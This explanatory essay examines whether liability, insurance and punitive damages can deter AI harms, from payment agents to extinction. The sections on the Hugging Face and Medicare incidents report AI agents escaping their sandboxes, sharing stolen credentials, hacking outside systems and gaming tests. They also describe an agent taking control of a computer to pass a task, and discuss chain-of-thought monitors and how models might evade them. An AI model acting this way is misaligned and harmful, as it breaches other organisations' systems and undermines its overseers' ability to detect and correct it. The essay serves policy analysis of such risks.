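Suppose the agent pays in 4% of the tests. If thieves send it one such email a year, the chance of a wrong payment is 4%. If they send ten, the chance of at least one wrong payment is about 34%. The tests don't show how many emails thieves will send, so the insurer still needs claims data to set the premium. But the insurer can use the tests to see that an agent that fails 1% of them is safer than one that fails 4%, and offer the safer one a discount. Most cyber insurers couldn't do this with a questionnaire. The comparison holds only if real thieves use tricks similar to the testers'.

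Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurance can work for some AI risks. Self-driving car crashes are hard to hide and could become frequent enough to study. Insurers such as Munich Re, which has a policy on error rates, have also sold guarantees for narrow AI systems for years. AI failures are also often accidents, which involve no hacker looking for a way around new safeguards.

A chatbot that talks to a suicidal teenager is a much harder case. Serious harm is rare compared with the number of users, the danger may appear only after months of conversation, and tests with simulated users may miss that danger. Courts haven't settled what the developer should have done. An insurer may reduce its payouts more cheaply with a good lawyer and a prominent warning than with a long study of how the chatbot behaves. Insurance would still help compensate the family if they won their lawsuit, but it probably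 wouldn't make the chatbot safer.

For ordinary AI harms, insurance can make companies safer when the insurer tests the system and the result changes the price or the terms. An AI agent that makes payments is a good candidate for this kind of insurance. But most AI cover today is probably "silent", meaning that the policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, and other insurers ask about AI only in a questionnaire. So for most companies that use AI, insurance mainly moves the cost. Specialist insurers such as AIUC may do more to make companies safer, but they cover only a small part of the market.

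Both Trout and his critics want companies to disclose more about AI risks and incidents. California's SB 53 requires this of large AI developers, but an insurer won't learn much from those disclosures about how a payments company has set up its AI agent. The most useful records would include deployers that lost nothing, and would show which safeguards each deployer had, whether they were working, and what it lost.

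## Why do damages fail to deter the largest harms?

Insurers and uninsured companies have a financial reason to prevent only the losses they would have to pay for. For most AI errors, that means the whole loss. But no company can pay more than it has, so its financial reason to prevent a harm stops growing once the damages would exceed its assets.

### A company can lose only what it has

In the standard model, a company that causes an accident pays *h*, the full harm. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied what changes when a court orders a company to pay more than its assets and insurance can cover. A company with assets *A* and no insurance pays either the harm or its assets, whichever is smaller. It therefore chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise this sum:

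x + p(x) min(h, A)

Once a harm exceeds a company's assets, the company pays the same amount however large the harm is. It therefore takes the same care to avoid a disaster that costs twice its assets as one that costs 100 times its assets.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss is $10 billion a year. The company can lose only $1 trillion, so its expected loss is $1 billion a year. Suppose also that better safeguards would halve that chance and cost $2 billion a year. They would save society $5 billion a year but the company only $500 million, so the company wouldn't buy them. It would buy them only if it had at least $4 trillion to lose.

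The company has even less reason to limit how bad the disaster gets. An emergency shut-off that reduced the harm from $10 trillion to $2 trillion, without making the disaster less likely, would save society $8 billion a year but save the company nothing, because the company would lose its $1 trillion either way.

The limit can also make a more dangerous product cheaper for the company. Suppose one design has a 1% yearly chance of causing $200 billion of harm, and another has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion. Society's expected loss is $2 billion a year with the first design and $10 billion with the second. The company would expect to pay $2 billion a year in damages with the first and $1 billion with the second, so it has a reason to choose the second, even though the expected harm is five times as large.

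Negligence law can do slightly better than strict liability here. Suppose the safeguards cost $800 million a year, and a court would treat them as reasonable care. Under strict liability, they still save the company only $500 million, so it doesn't buy them. Under negligence, a company that has the safeguards owes nothing, so it buys them to avoid the full $1 billion of expected damages. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) also finds that the two rules create different incentives when a company can't pay in full. So the strict liability in the proposed CLAIM Act wouldn't solve this problem, and could make it worse for some precautions. But negligence has this advantage only if the court knows which safeguards to expect, and it may not know that for a frontier model.

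MacMinn points out that Shavell's analysis treats care as effort rather than money. Money spent on care is no longer available to victims, so a company that might go bankrupt pays for care partly with money that victims would have collected. This effect is small in the example. Spending $2 billion on safeguards reduces what victims could collect from $1 trillion to $998 billion, which lowers the company's expected damages by another $1 million a year. The effect could matter more for a start-up that spends a large share of its money on safety.

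### From payable harms to extinction

The table applies the model to the same $1 trillion company, with a 0.1% yearly chance of each harm. The extinction figure is based on about 8 billion lives at $1 million each, only to give a sense of scale.

| Harm | Society's expected yearly loss | Company's expected damages | Most it would pay to halve them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payable: $500 billion | $500 million | $500 million | $250 million |
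| Beyond all assets: $10 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| No survivors: human extinction | $8 trillion | $0 | $0 |

Large companies, at least, should be able to pay damages for most AI accidents. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* gives examples of harms that insurance might cover, such as a robot injuring workers or a cyberattack spreading through a shared supplier. It adds that insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI causes harm on a "civilizational scale".

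*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses two disasters to illustrate when harms exceed a company's assets. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, which a few of the richest companies could pay. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and no company could pay for an engineered virus that did as much damage.

If humanity went extinct, no one would be left to sue or hear the case. Damages would also be impossible to collect if people survived but no court could enforce a judgment, for example because an AI system had taken control of the government.

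Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish the "disappearing defendant", who escapes paying altogether, from the judgment-proof defendant, who can't pay in full. Higher damages can make up for victims who don't sue, but they add no pressure on a company that would already lose everything. Such a company would take more care if it had more to lose.

Neither remedy works for extinction, because the company would never have to pay. Multiplying the damages would not change that, and neither would the company having more money. Weil therefore proposes charging companies for such risks in advance, through lawsuits over smaller harms.

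### Why the fair premium for extinction is zero

An insurer would have no claims to pay if everyone died, so covering extinction would not increase its expected costs. The fair premium is therefore zero, whether the chance of extinction is 0.1% or 10%.

This leaves a testing firm with nothing to sell to insurers. If it found a way to halve the chance of extinction, the fair premium would still be zero. It couldn't charge the developer a share of the savings on damages either, because there wouldn't be any. A developer might still buy the testing because its founders want to live, but liability and insurance wouldn't have created that demand.

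Insurers can calculate a fair premium for harms that exceed a company's assets, but the company has little reason to pay it. If the $1 trillion company bought $9 trillion of cover against the $10 trillion harm, victims would collect $9 trillion from the insurer and the remaining $1 trillion from the company. The company would pay a fair premium of $9 billion a year and protect none of its own money. Full cover would cost it $10 billion a year to remove an expected annual loss of $1 billion. This weak incentive is the main argument for making cover compulsory or making developers share each other's losses.

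### What Anthropic told its investors

In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a company must give US regulators before it sells shares to the public. Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. Anthropic warned that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people at the company share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

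Anthropic also warned that a catastrophic AI incident may be more than any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry "in the aggregate", could cover, according to National Law Review. The company said it might be left with "potentially significant uninsured losses".

The warning about extinction is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks extinction is. Companies list risks partly so that investors can't later complain they weren't warned, and adding another warning is easy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, complains that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. The insurance warning is better evidence, because Anthropic presumably knows what cover it has been able to buy. It also fits what Aon and Testudo have said about the market.

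Few companies have more money to pay damages with than Anthropic. At the end of June, it had more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* puts its total assets on 30 June at $147.4 billion. In November it received about $79 billion from selling shares to the public, and another $26 billion from a group of technology companies. The June assets and the new money total roughly $250 billion.

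Investors valued the whole company at much more. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, including shares due to employees and others, and more than $2 trillion when trading opened. Shareholders could lose all of that value, but victims couldn't collect most of it, because it depends on future profits that a company facing ruinous claims probably wouldn't earn. Market value is therefore a better guide than assets to how much care the owners have reason to take, though not to how much victims would receive.

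By either measure, Anthropic could pay for a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina but not for one on the scale of the pandemic. If it had $250 billion of assets and caused $16 trillion of harm, victims would get less than two cents for each dollar they lost. Its shareholders would lose at most $2 trillion, an eighth of the harm.

Victims might also have to share the assets with Anthropic's suppliers. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Suppose a disaster costing $125 billion put Anthropic out of business, and its suppliers claimed a quarter of those commitments, or $224 billion. If all creditors ranked equally, victims would get about 72 cents on the dollar, even though the harm equaled half of Anthropic's assets.

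Smaller developers reach the limit of what they can pay at much lower levels of harm. A start-up with $100 million can pay for only a tenth of a $1 billion harm.

### Wouldn't the owners die too?

One objection is that a developer's owners and staff would fear human extinction even without the threat of damages, because they would die too. Many also have children, and presumably care about other people.

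This objection is serious, but it depends on the numbers. Suppose a founder owns 2% of the $1 trillion company, a stake of $20 billion. Her share of the $2 billion safeguards is $40 million. The safeguards halve a 0.1% chance of extinction, which reduces her chance of dying by 0.05 percentage points. If she counts her death as the loss of her stake plus $10 million for her life, that reduction is worth about $10 million to her, so she would refuse to pay $40 million for it if she thought only of herself.

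An owner's fear of death gives her about as much incentive to adopt safeguards as the threat of bankruptcy would, because she loses her stake in the company either way. Her calculation leaves out the safeguards' value to the rest of humanity, which would be about $4 trillion a year at $1 million a life.

But if she thought the yearly chance of extinction was 10% and the safeguards would halve it, they would be worth about $1 billion to her, and she would gladly pay $40 million for them. She would buy them purely to save herself if she thought the yearly chance was above about 0.4%. So the objection is strongest when the people in charge believe the danger is large and know of a fairly cheap way to reduce it.

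#### They disagree about the danger

Friedman cites a 2023 survey of over 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5%, and a tenth put it at 25% or more. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern AI, puts it above 50%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a range of 10% to 25%. These estimates cover all AI over many years, so they can't be compared directly with the founder's yearly 0.4%, but a founder who shared Hinton's view would probably be well above the turning point. Fear of death would not make a founder more cautious if they thought the danger was close to zero.

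Developers who underestimate the danger are the most likely to go ahead. Suppose five companies consider a training method that really has a 1% chance of disaster, and their estimates range from 0.1% to 2%. Four might reject the method, but the company that estimated 0.1% could still use it. Trout identifies such overconfidence as a particular problem in a young industry full of start-ups.

An insurer's premium can correct an owner's optimism about ordinary claims, but no insurer has the same reason to study the chance of extinction.

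#### They compete

A developer that spends more on safety bears the full cost but reduces only part of the danger. Suppose there is a 1% yearly chance of extinction, and five developers each contribute 0.2 percentage points of it. If one of them halves its contribution, the total falls only to 0.9%. If it slows down to do so and a less careful rival takes the lead, the total could rise. A founder who thinks she is more careful than her rivals can therefore conclude that going faster is safer.

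Elon Musk has described this reasoning fairly openly. Friedman quotes him saying he had been "dragging [his] feet" on AI and humanoid robots because he didn't want to make *Terminator* real. He then decided it would happen with or without him, and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator.

Amodei has called for the whole industry to slow down. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes his view that using an extra year or two to work on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong." But Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic won't slow down alone, beyond letting in outside evaluators. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also told investors that other developers might not adopt similar safety measures. If a chief executive who thinks a delay would help that much still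 wants his rivals to join in, fear of death can't be enough to make a developer slow down alone.

#### What developers have done

Some evidence points the other way. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

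Anthropic's structure makes that promise easier to keep. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. The seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so other shareholders who wanted faster growth couldn't outvote them. A trust whose members have no financial stake chooses most of the directors.

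Anthropic could also afford a fairly long delay. Its cash at the end of September and the money it raised in November come to about $237 billion, more than three times the $69.8 billion of commitments due within 12 months. A delay of several years would be harder to afford. Anthropic's income depends on how much customers use its models, but many of its computing costs are fixed, so it would lose its customers to rivals and still owe most of that $895 billion.

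OpenAI has already slowed its work without a court ordering it to pay damages for a catastrophe. A spokesperson said this autumn that it had paused training its most capable models and wouldn't resume until it had more safeguards. But the pause came after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and while Florida was suing it, so we can't tell how much of the decision came from fear of extinction.

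Self-preservation leads developers to pay for some safety work that the threat of damages wouldn't. It is least reliable for risks they think are small and for precautions that would let a rival overtake them. It also makes the market for safety work unpredictable, because a testing firm's sales would depend on what a handful of founders believe.

### Could investors punish smaller accidents?

Investors can react to an accident much faster than a court can, and without proof of negligence. If a small accident led them to expect larger ones, the fall in the share price could cost the developer's shareholders far more than the damages. A 5% fall in the share price of a company worth $1.5 trillion would cost them $75 billion, 50 times what Anthropic agreed to pay authors.

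Investors have so far reacted mildly to AI incidents. Before Anthropic's shares went on sale, the company had disclosed that its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and one of its models had sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic still sold its shares for $83, above the $70 to $78 it had planned, and they opened 34% higher (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The price might have been higher without the incidents, and they did fairly little damage, so a larger accident could still cause a sharp fall. But the sale would give developers little reason to fear how investors will respond to a minor one.

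An accident also hurts companies that didn't cause it. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any frontier developer could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry". Trout makes a similar point about an "AI Three Mile Island", after the 1979 Pennsylvania nuclear accident that damaged public trust in the whole nuclear industry. If an accident took $100 billion off the value of each of five developers, the one responsible would bear only a fifth of the loss. It would therefore spend too little on prevention, even if investors reacted strongly.

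Share prices deter extinction no better than damages do. Mowshowitz remarks that if Anthropic's AI killed everyone, the company's shares and bonds would "perform identically". Suppose a share in a careful developer would be worth $100 if humanity survives, and a share in a careless one $110. If the careless developer causes extinction, an investor dies whichever share she bought. Otherwise, she is $10 better off with the careless developer's share, so if she cares only about returns, she will pay more for it.

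### Courts can act before the harm

Courts can't award damages after extinction, but they can order a company to stop a dangerous activity before it causes harm. On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups asked a California court for such an order. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The groups want to stop the companies from developing more advanced models, and they cite Anthropic's statement about insurers as evidence of the danger.

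Some states are also asking courts to restrict AI development. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the judge hadn't ruled by mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking financial penalties and an order barring it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

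An order like that could create a lot of paid safety work, because OpenAI would need evidence to convince the judge. It also wouldn't depend on how much a company can pay, since a developer with $1 billion would have to stop just as one with $1 trillion would. But the claimants first have to persuade a court to restrain some of the world's most valuable companies over a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The non-profits are relying on a law against unfair business practices, which is an unusual basis for halting a whole field of research.

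## Does safety work bought against small harms also reduce the largest ones?

Nobody could sue a developer over human extinction, but the safety work a developer does to avoid smaller claims may also make extinction less likely. Suppose a developer expects to pay $500 million a year in damages because its agents sometimes break into other companies' systems. Monitoring the agents would cost $200 million a year and halve those damages, so the developer buys it and saves a net $50 million a year. If the same monitoring also halves the chance that an agent causes human extinction, everyone else benefits without paying for it.

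The developer still buys only as much monitoring as the smaller harms justify. If another $100 million a year would halve the chance of extinction again but prevent only $20 million of ordinary damages, it won't spend the money.

### When does one precaution cover both?

Safety work aimed at small harms also reduces the largest ones only if they share a cause. An agent that steals a password because it can't finish its task in the permitted way has a fault that could do far more damage in a more capable agent. Correcting a chatbot's factual error, such as an invented refund policy, does little to stop an agent from stealing passwords.

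The fix also has to work against both small harms and the largest ones. A $50,000 payment limit caps the loss when an agent misreads an invoice, but not when an agent can hack the payment software and remove the limit.

Small failures also have to come before large ones, or the developer at least has to expect them. Otherwise the developer has no reason to fear small claims, and its engineers have no failures to learn from.

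The table applies these conditions to seven kinds of safety work. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Task | Ordinary harm that pays for it | Shared cause? | Does the fix work at both scales? | Do small failures come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking for false answers | Bad advice, defamation | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |
| Preventing data leaks | Exposed customer records | Partly | Partly | Yes |
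| Limiting agents' permissions | Wrong payments, deleted files | Yes | Until agents can get round the limits | Yes |
| Monitoring agents | Wrong payments, break-ins | Yes | Mostly, if someone can stop the agent in time | Yes |
| Securing model weights | Theft by competitors | Yes | Against most thieves | Perhaps not |
| Detecting deception | Agents that claim to have finished work they haven't done | Probably | Unknown | Only if the deception fails |
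| Testing for help with biological weapons | Almost none | No | Little overlap | Probably not |

Checking for false answers is easy to sell because businesses see them often, but it probably reduces catastrophic risk the least of the safety tasks with many buyers. Preventing data leaks does somewhat more. Keeping passwords out of a rogue agent's reach would hinder it, although filtering customers' names out of a chatbot's answers wouldn't.

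Limiting and monitoring what agents do seems much more likely to reduce the largest harms too. AIUC-1, for instance, already requires certified businesses to restrict which tools an agent can use and to record each use. Those controls cover only the certified business's own agent, but a firm that learns to monitor payment agents well can also sell its monitoring software to a frontier developer.

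Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. Because the weights are valuable, a developer has a strong reason to protect them even if no one would sue. But the developer may adopt only enough security to keep out competitors, which might not keep out a foreign intelligence service.

Deception is harder to judge. A software company will pay to catch an agent that claims to have run tests it never ran. The same method might expose a model hiding a dangerous plan, though that model might be much better at hiding.

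Hardly any ordinary companies buy tests of whether an AI model could help make biological weapons. The tests require specialist biologists, and a bank gains almost nothing from knowing whether its chatbot could help make a virus.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The best-documented test of these conditions is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, although OpenAI wrote many of the documents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with no direct internet access. But they could reach an internal service for installing software, and they used it to post messages to one another and to get onto the internet.

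Agents that were stuck then looked for solutions elsewhere. On 10 July one of them shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials it had found in public sources. Over the next two days, agents exploited previously unknown flaws, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data. They were trying to cheat on the test. Most already had the right answer but wrongly thought the grader would also check how they had found it, so the break-in gained them nothing.

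The same cause does seem capable of producing both small and large harms. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an agent in training that had to make a social media post show a particular time. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself full control of the computer and changed the time there. OpenAI's training process rewarded the agent for succeeding, which made such behaviour more likely. Customers wouldn't want an agent that did this on their computers, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to fix it.

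One likely fix is to let agents give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. A customer who pays for an agent's time would also want it to stop.

Small failures also came first. An agent left the first message on 12 May, and agents had reached the internet by 26 May. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July didn't understand what the agents had been doing. They had the service rebuilt, which wiped the message board, and restarted the tests. Agents had set up a new board by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several such signs and failed to act on them.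 Early failures therefore help only if someone with the authority to stop the work hears about them.

### Would the commercial safeguards have worked?

OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and controls it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by more than 99%. This is encouraging because OpenAI built those safeguards for paying customers.

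The reduction matters less when many agents work at once. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 10% chance of trying to break out, and better safeguards cut that chance to 0.1%. If the agents act independently, there is still a 63% chance that at least one tries. If that agent succeeds, it can tell the others how, as agents did on OpenAI's message board.

OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The company says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so we'd expect the current monitors to catch the same behaviour. We'd learn more from testing them on a different kind of break-in.

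OpenAI wasn't using these monitors or its product safeguards during the tests that led to the breach. It had a good reason to switch off some safeguards, because a filter that blocks hacking would prevent a test of how well a model can hack. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring. A developer that spends on safety where it has customers may protect its products well but leave its newest research models, which have no customers, with much weaker safeguards.

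This is probably the most important limit on spillover, because new dangers are likely to appear first in those models. Deployers can't remove this limit either. A payments company may insist on excellent monitoring of its own agent, but it has no say over how OpenAI tests an unreleased model.

The outside evidence doesn't establish why OpenAI missed the earlier warnings. The research groups METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

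### Who bore the harm?

Intruders got into Hugging Face's systems, and some private data was exposed. OpenAI was also harmed, because its agents caused an outage and later took control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

Hugging Face isn't known to have claimed damages. On 29 September a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI over the breach in a California court. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access, and says that responding to the incident diverted its own work and resources. LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the access knowingly or through "willful blindness". OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

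An earlier break-in was smaller but took much longer to come to light. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending in Australia failed to get data from one government agency, then hacked into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that this agent also lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. The agent read internal files and created a small test file, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

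OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but didn't tell the Australian agency until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, when it wrote to an address for tip-offs from the public. Government staff then spent days confirming the flaw and securing the portal, so Australian taxpayers bore much of the cost. OpenAI isn't expected to face penalties, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach minor, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*.

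If OpenAI had kept quiet about its breach, Australia might never have known who was responsible. A developer that discovers break-ins by its agents can avoid many claims by not reporting them, which reduces its expected damages and therefore its incentive to prevent the next one. Jose reports in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* that OpenAI and Anthropic have told Australia's parliament they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents. They acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report.

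Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems during tests, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of agents misbehaving. Many may be trivial, but they suggest that small failures are common enough to learn from.

### Why did OpenAI respond?

By late August, OpenAI had paused part of its training for models it planned to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It had also moved staff to security and alignment and locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests its most capable models with tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI hasn't said how much these measures cost, but says they came at "significant cost and delays to frontier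 research".

The threat of damages probably explains only a small part of this. Even if Hugging Face had won $20 million for its engineers' lost time, a delay to OpenAI's largest training run could easily have cost more. OpenAI also took these steps before LASST sued, but that is weaker evidence, because a company can respond to a lawsuit it expects.

OpenAI had other reasons to act. Its agents had attacked its own network, and it sells agents to businesses that need to trust them. It also says it was preparing for Astra, a more capable model, and called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world. So it probably acted partly to protect its reputation and partly because it feared a worse accident.

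Fear of regulation may have contributed, but it is hard to separate from fear of bad publicity. Australia announced its response only in November, after OpenAI had made these changes. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 and set up a regulator that can impose penalties. But the review behind those plans recommends only that officials consider reporting requirements, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

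If reputation matters more than damages, spending on safety will depend on which failures become public. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion into its systems, so OpenAI moved quickly once it had traced the breach to its own agents. But OpenAI took about a month to tell Australia about a breach that nobody else had noticed.

### Could fixing small failures hide large ones?

A developer that fears claims and bad publicity may learn to prevent visible failures without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose its agents have a 10% chance each year of causing a small public incident and a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that the catastrophe comes first, before any small incident has given a warning, is about 1%. If the developer cuts the chance of a small incident to 1% and leaves the chance of a catastrophe unchanged, its safety record will be much better, but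 the chance that the catastrophe comes first will rise to about 9%.

Chain-of-thought monitoring could lead to this result. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often wrote down what they were doing, and one called its actions "arguably unauthorized". If OpenAI trained its models until the monitors stopped raising alarms, the models might stop breaking into other systems, or they might just stop writing about it. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents had tried to fool human reviewers, so the incident is a poor test of whether its monitors would catch a model that tried to.

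Precautions that limit what an agent can do are less vulnerable to this problem. A properly isolated computer contains an agent whether or not the agent reveals its plans, unless the agent finds a flaw in the isolation.

Managers can hide failures too. According to the Hindustan Times, David Sacks has suggested that insurers could use safety problems reported inside a company to deny its executives personal liability cover. This might give executives a strong reason to fix reported problems, but it would also give them a reason to discourage staff from reporting any.

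Weil wants to use lawsuits over small harms to deter large ones, but he told Filan he worries that companies might "iron out all the practically compensable cases without actually solving the catastrophic risk." Practically compensable cases are those where the harm is small enough for a company to pay for. He would therefore make a company pay more in damages when preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk.

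Filan also raised the possibility that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, with nothing in between. Weil gave examples of cases in between. An AI system running a clinical trial might trick people into taking a risky drug because its only goal was to finish the trial, even if it was caught afterwards. Another might scam people online to gather resources for a takeover and fail. A system with dangerous goals may have a reason to act too early, because its developer could change those goals in the next round of training.

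Online commenters have pressed Weil on the same point. One worried that lawsuits would deter only small incidents, and only if the AI system or its owner didn't take control before the courts could finish a complex case. Weil agreed that his approach wouldn't work very well if the people running AI companies expected warning shots to be rare. The commenter replied that they had no real sense of how common warning shots would be.

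The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that agents which break rules to finish a task will cause small, visible failures first. They are much weaker evidence about biological weapons, because someone who uses a model to design a virus might keep every failed attempt secret, and the first success could be the catastrophe. Weil accepts that dangers without near misses would need other policy tools.

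## Could courts charge companies for a catastrophe before it happens?

Courts can't award damages after human extinction, but they can after a smaller accident that could have been much worse. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposed that the company should then pay for both the harm it caused and the catastrophe it risked. He calls the risk of such a catastrophe "uninsurable risk", meaning that the harm would be too large for any damages award or insurance policy to cover.

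Weil's proposal combines strict liability for frontier AI with a new kind of punitive damages. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested something similar called "foom liability". "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so quickly that nobody can stop it, and Hanson wanted damages to rise steeply when an accident showed signs of that. Weil's version also covers other catastrophes, such as terrorists using a model to build a biological weapon.

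### Is frontier AI an abnormally dangerous activity?

If your neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand, your neighbour has to pay even if the cage was a good one. Weil uses this example in *Your AI Breaks It?* to explain strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Courts apply it to a few activities, such as keeping wild animals and blasting with dynamite, because they are uncommon and can badly hurt other people even when done carefully. Weil wants the same rule for developing frontier AI.

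His main complaint about negligence is that a victim has to name a precaution the developer should have taken. If a model starts stealing for reasons no scientist could have predicted, there may be no such precaution, in which case the victim gets nothing.

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, disagrees in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He points out that releasing a dangerous product can itself be negligent. A Pennsylvania court, for example, has held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by claiming that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In a suicide case, OpenAI instead argued that it had tested its model thoroughly.

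This is a good answer when a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself, because few juries would excuse that. It is weaker when a developer has run every test experts recommend and releases a model that still has a small chance of causing a disaster. The jury would then have to decide whether the release was worth the risk, and it might well defer to the experts.

Judges may not accept the comparison with tigers. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that courts consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is and how common it is. The last factor helps Weil's argument, because very few companies train frontier models. But courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and they usually don't apply strict liability to the maker of a dangerous object once it has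 been sold. A gun shop isn't strictly liable when a customer shoots someone.

Ramakrishnan adds that the latest version of the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, rules out strict liability of this kind for any activity in common use. Weil's argument could therefore weaken as more companies learn to build powerful models. A legislature could avoid the problem by declaring frontier AI abnormally dangerous by statute.

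### How would the punitive damages work?

Strict liability does nothing about extinction, because the developer still wouldn't have to pay. Weil's punitive damages are meant to fill that gap. In Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the amount that one claimant would receive is:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | Punitive damages for one claimant |
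| N | Expected cost of the uninsurable harm that the company risked |
| CP | The claimant's compensatory damages |
| CT | Total expected harm of the kind that the company could pay for |
| EP | How far preventing this claimant's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk |
| EA | The average of that measure across all the payable harms |

If precautions that halve the claimant's expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.

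Suppose a developer deploys an agent that has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a $100 million incident and a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of causing a catastrophe valued at $50 trillion. The catastrophe's expected cost, N, is $50 million. The incident's expected cost, CT, is $1 million. To keep things simple, suppose also that all the victims' injuries are equally closely linked to the catastrophe, so the last part of the formula equals 1. If the incident happens, the victims together receive $100 million in compensation and this much in punitive damages:

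$50 million × ($100 million / $1 million) = $5 billion

That is 50 times the compensation, but the developer has only a 1% chance of having to pay it, so its expected punitive damages are $50 million, the same as the expected cost of the catastrophe. Shavell's remedy for victims who don't sue uses the same arithmetic.

Punitive damages would give the developer a much larger incentive to spend on safety. Under strict liability alone, it expects to pay $1 million, so a test that halved both risks would be worth up to $500,000 to it. With the punitive damages, it expects to pay $51 million, and the same test would be worth up to $25.5 million.

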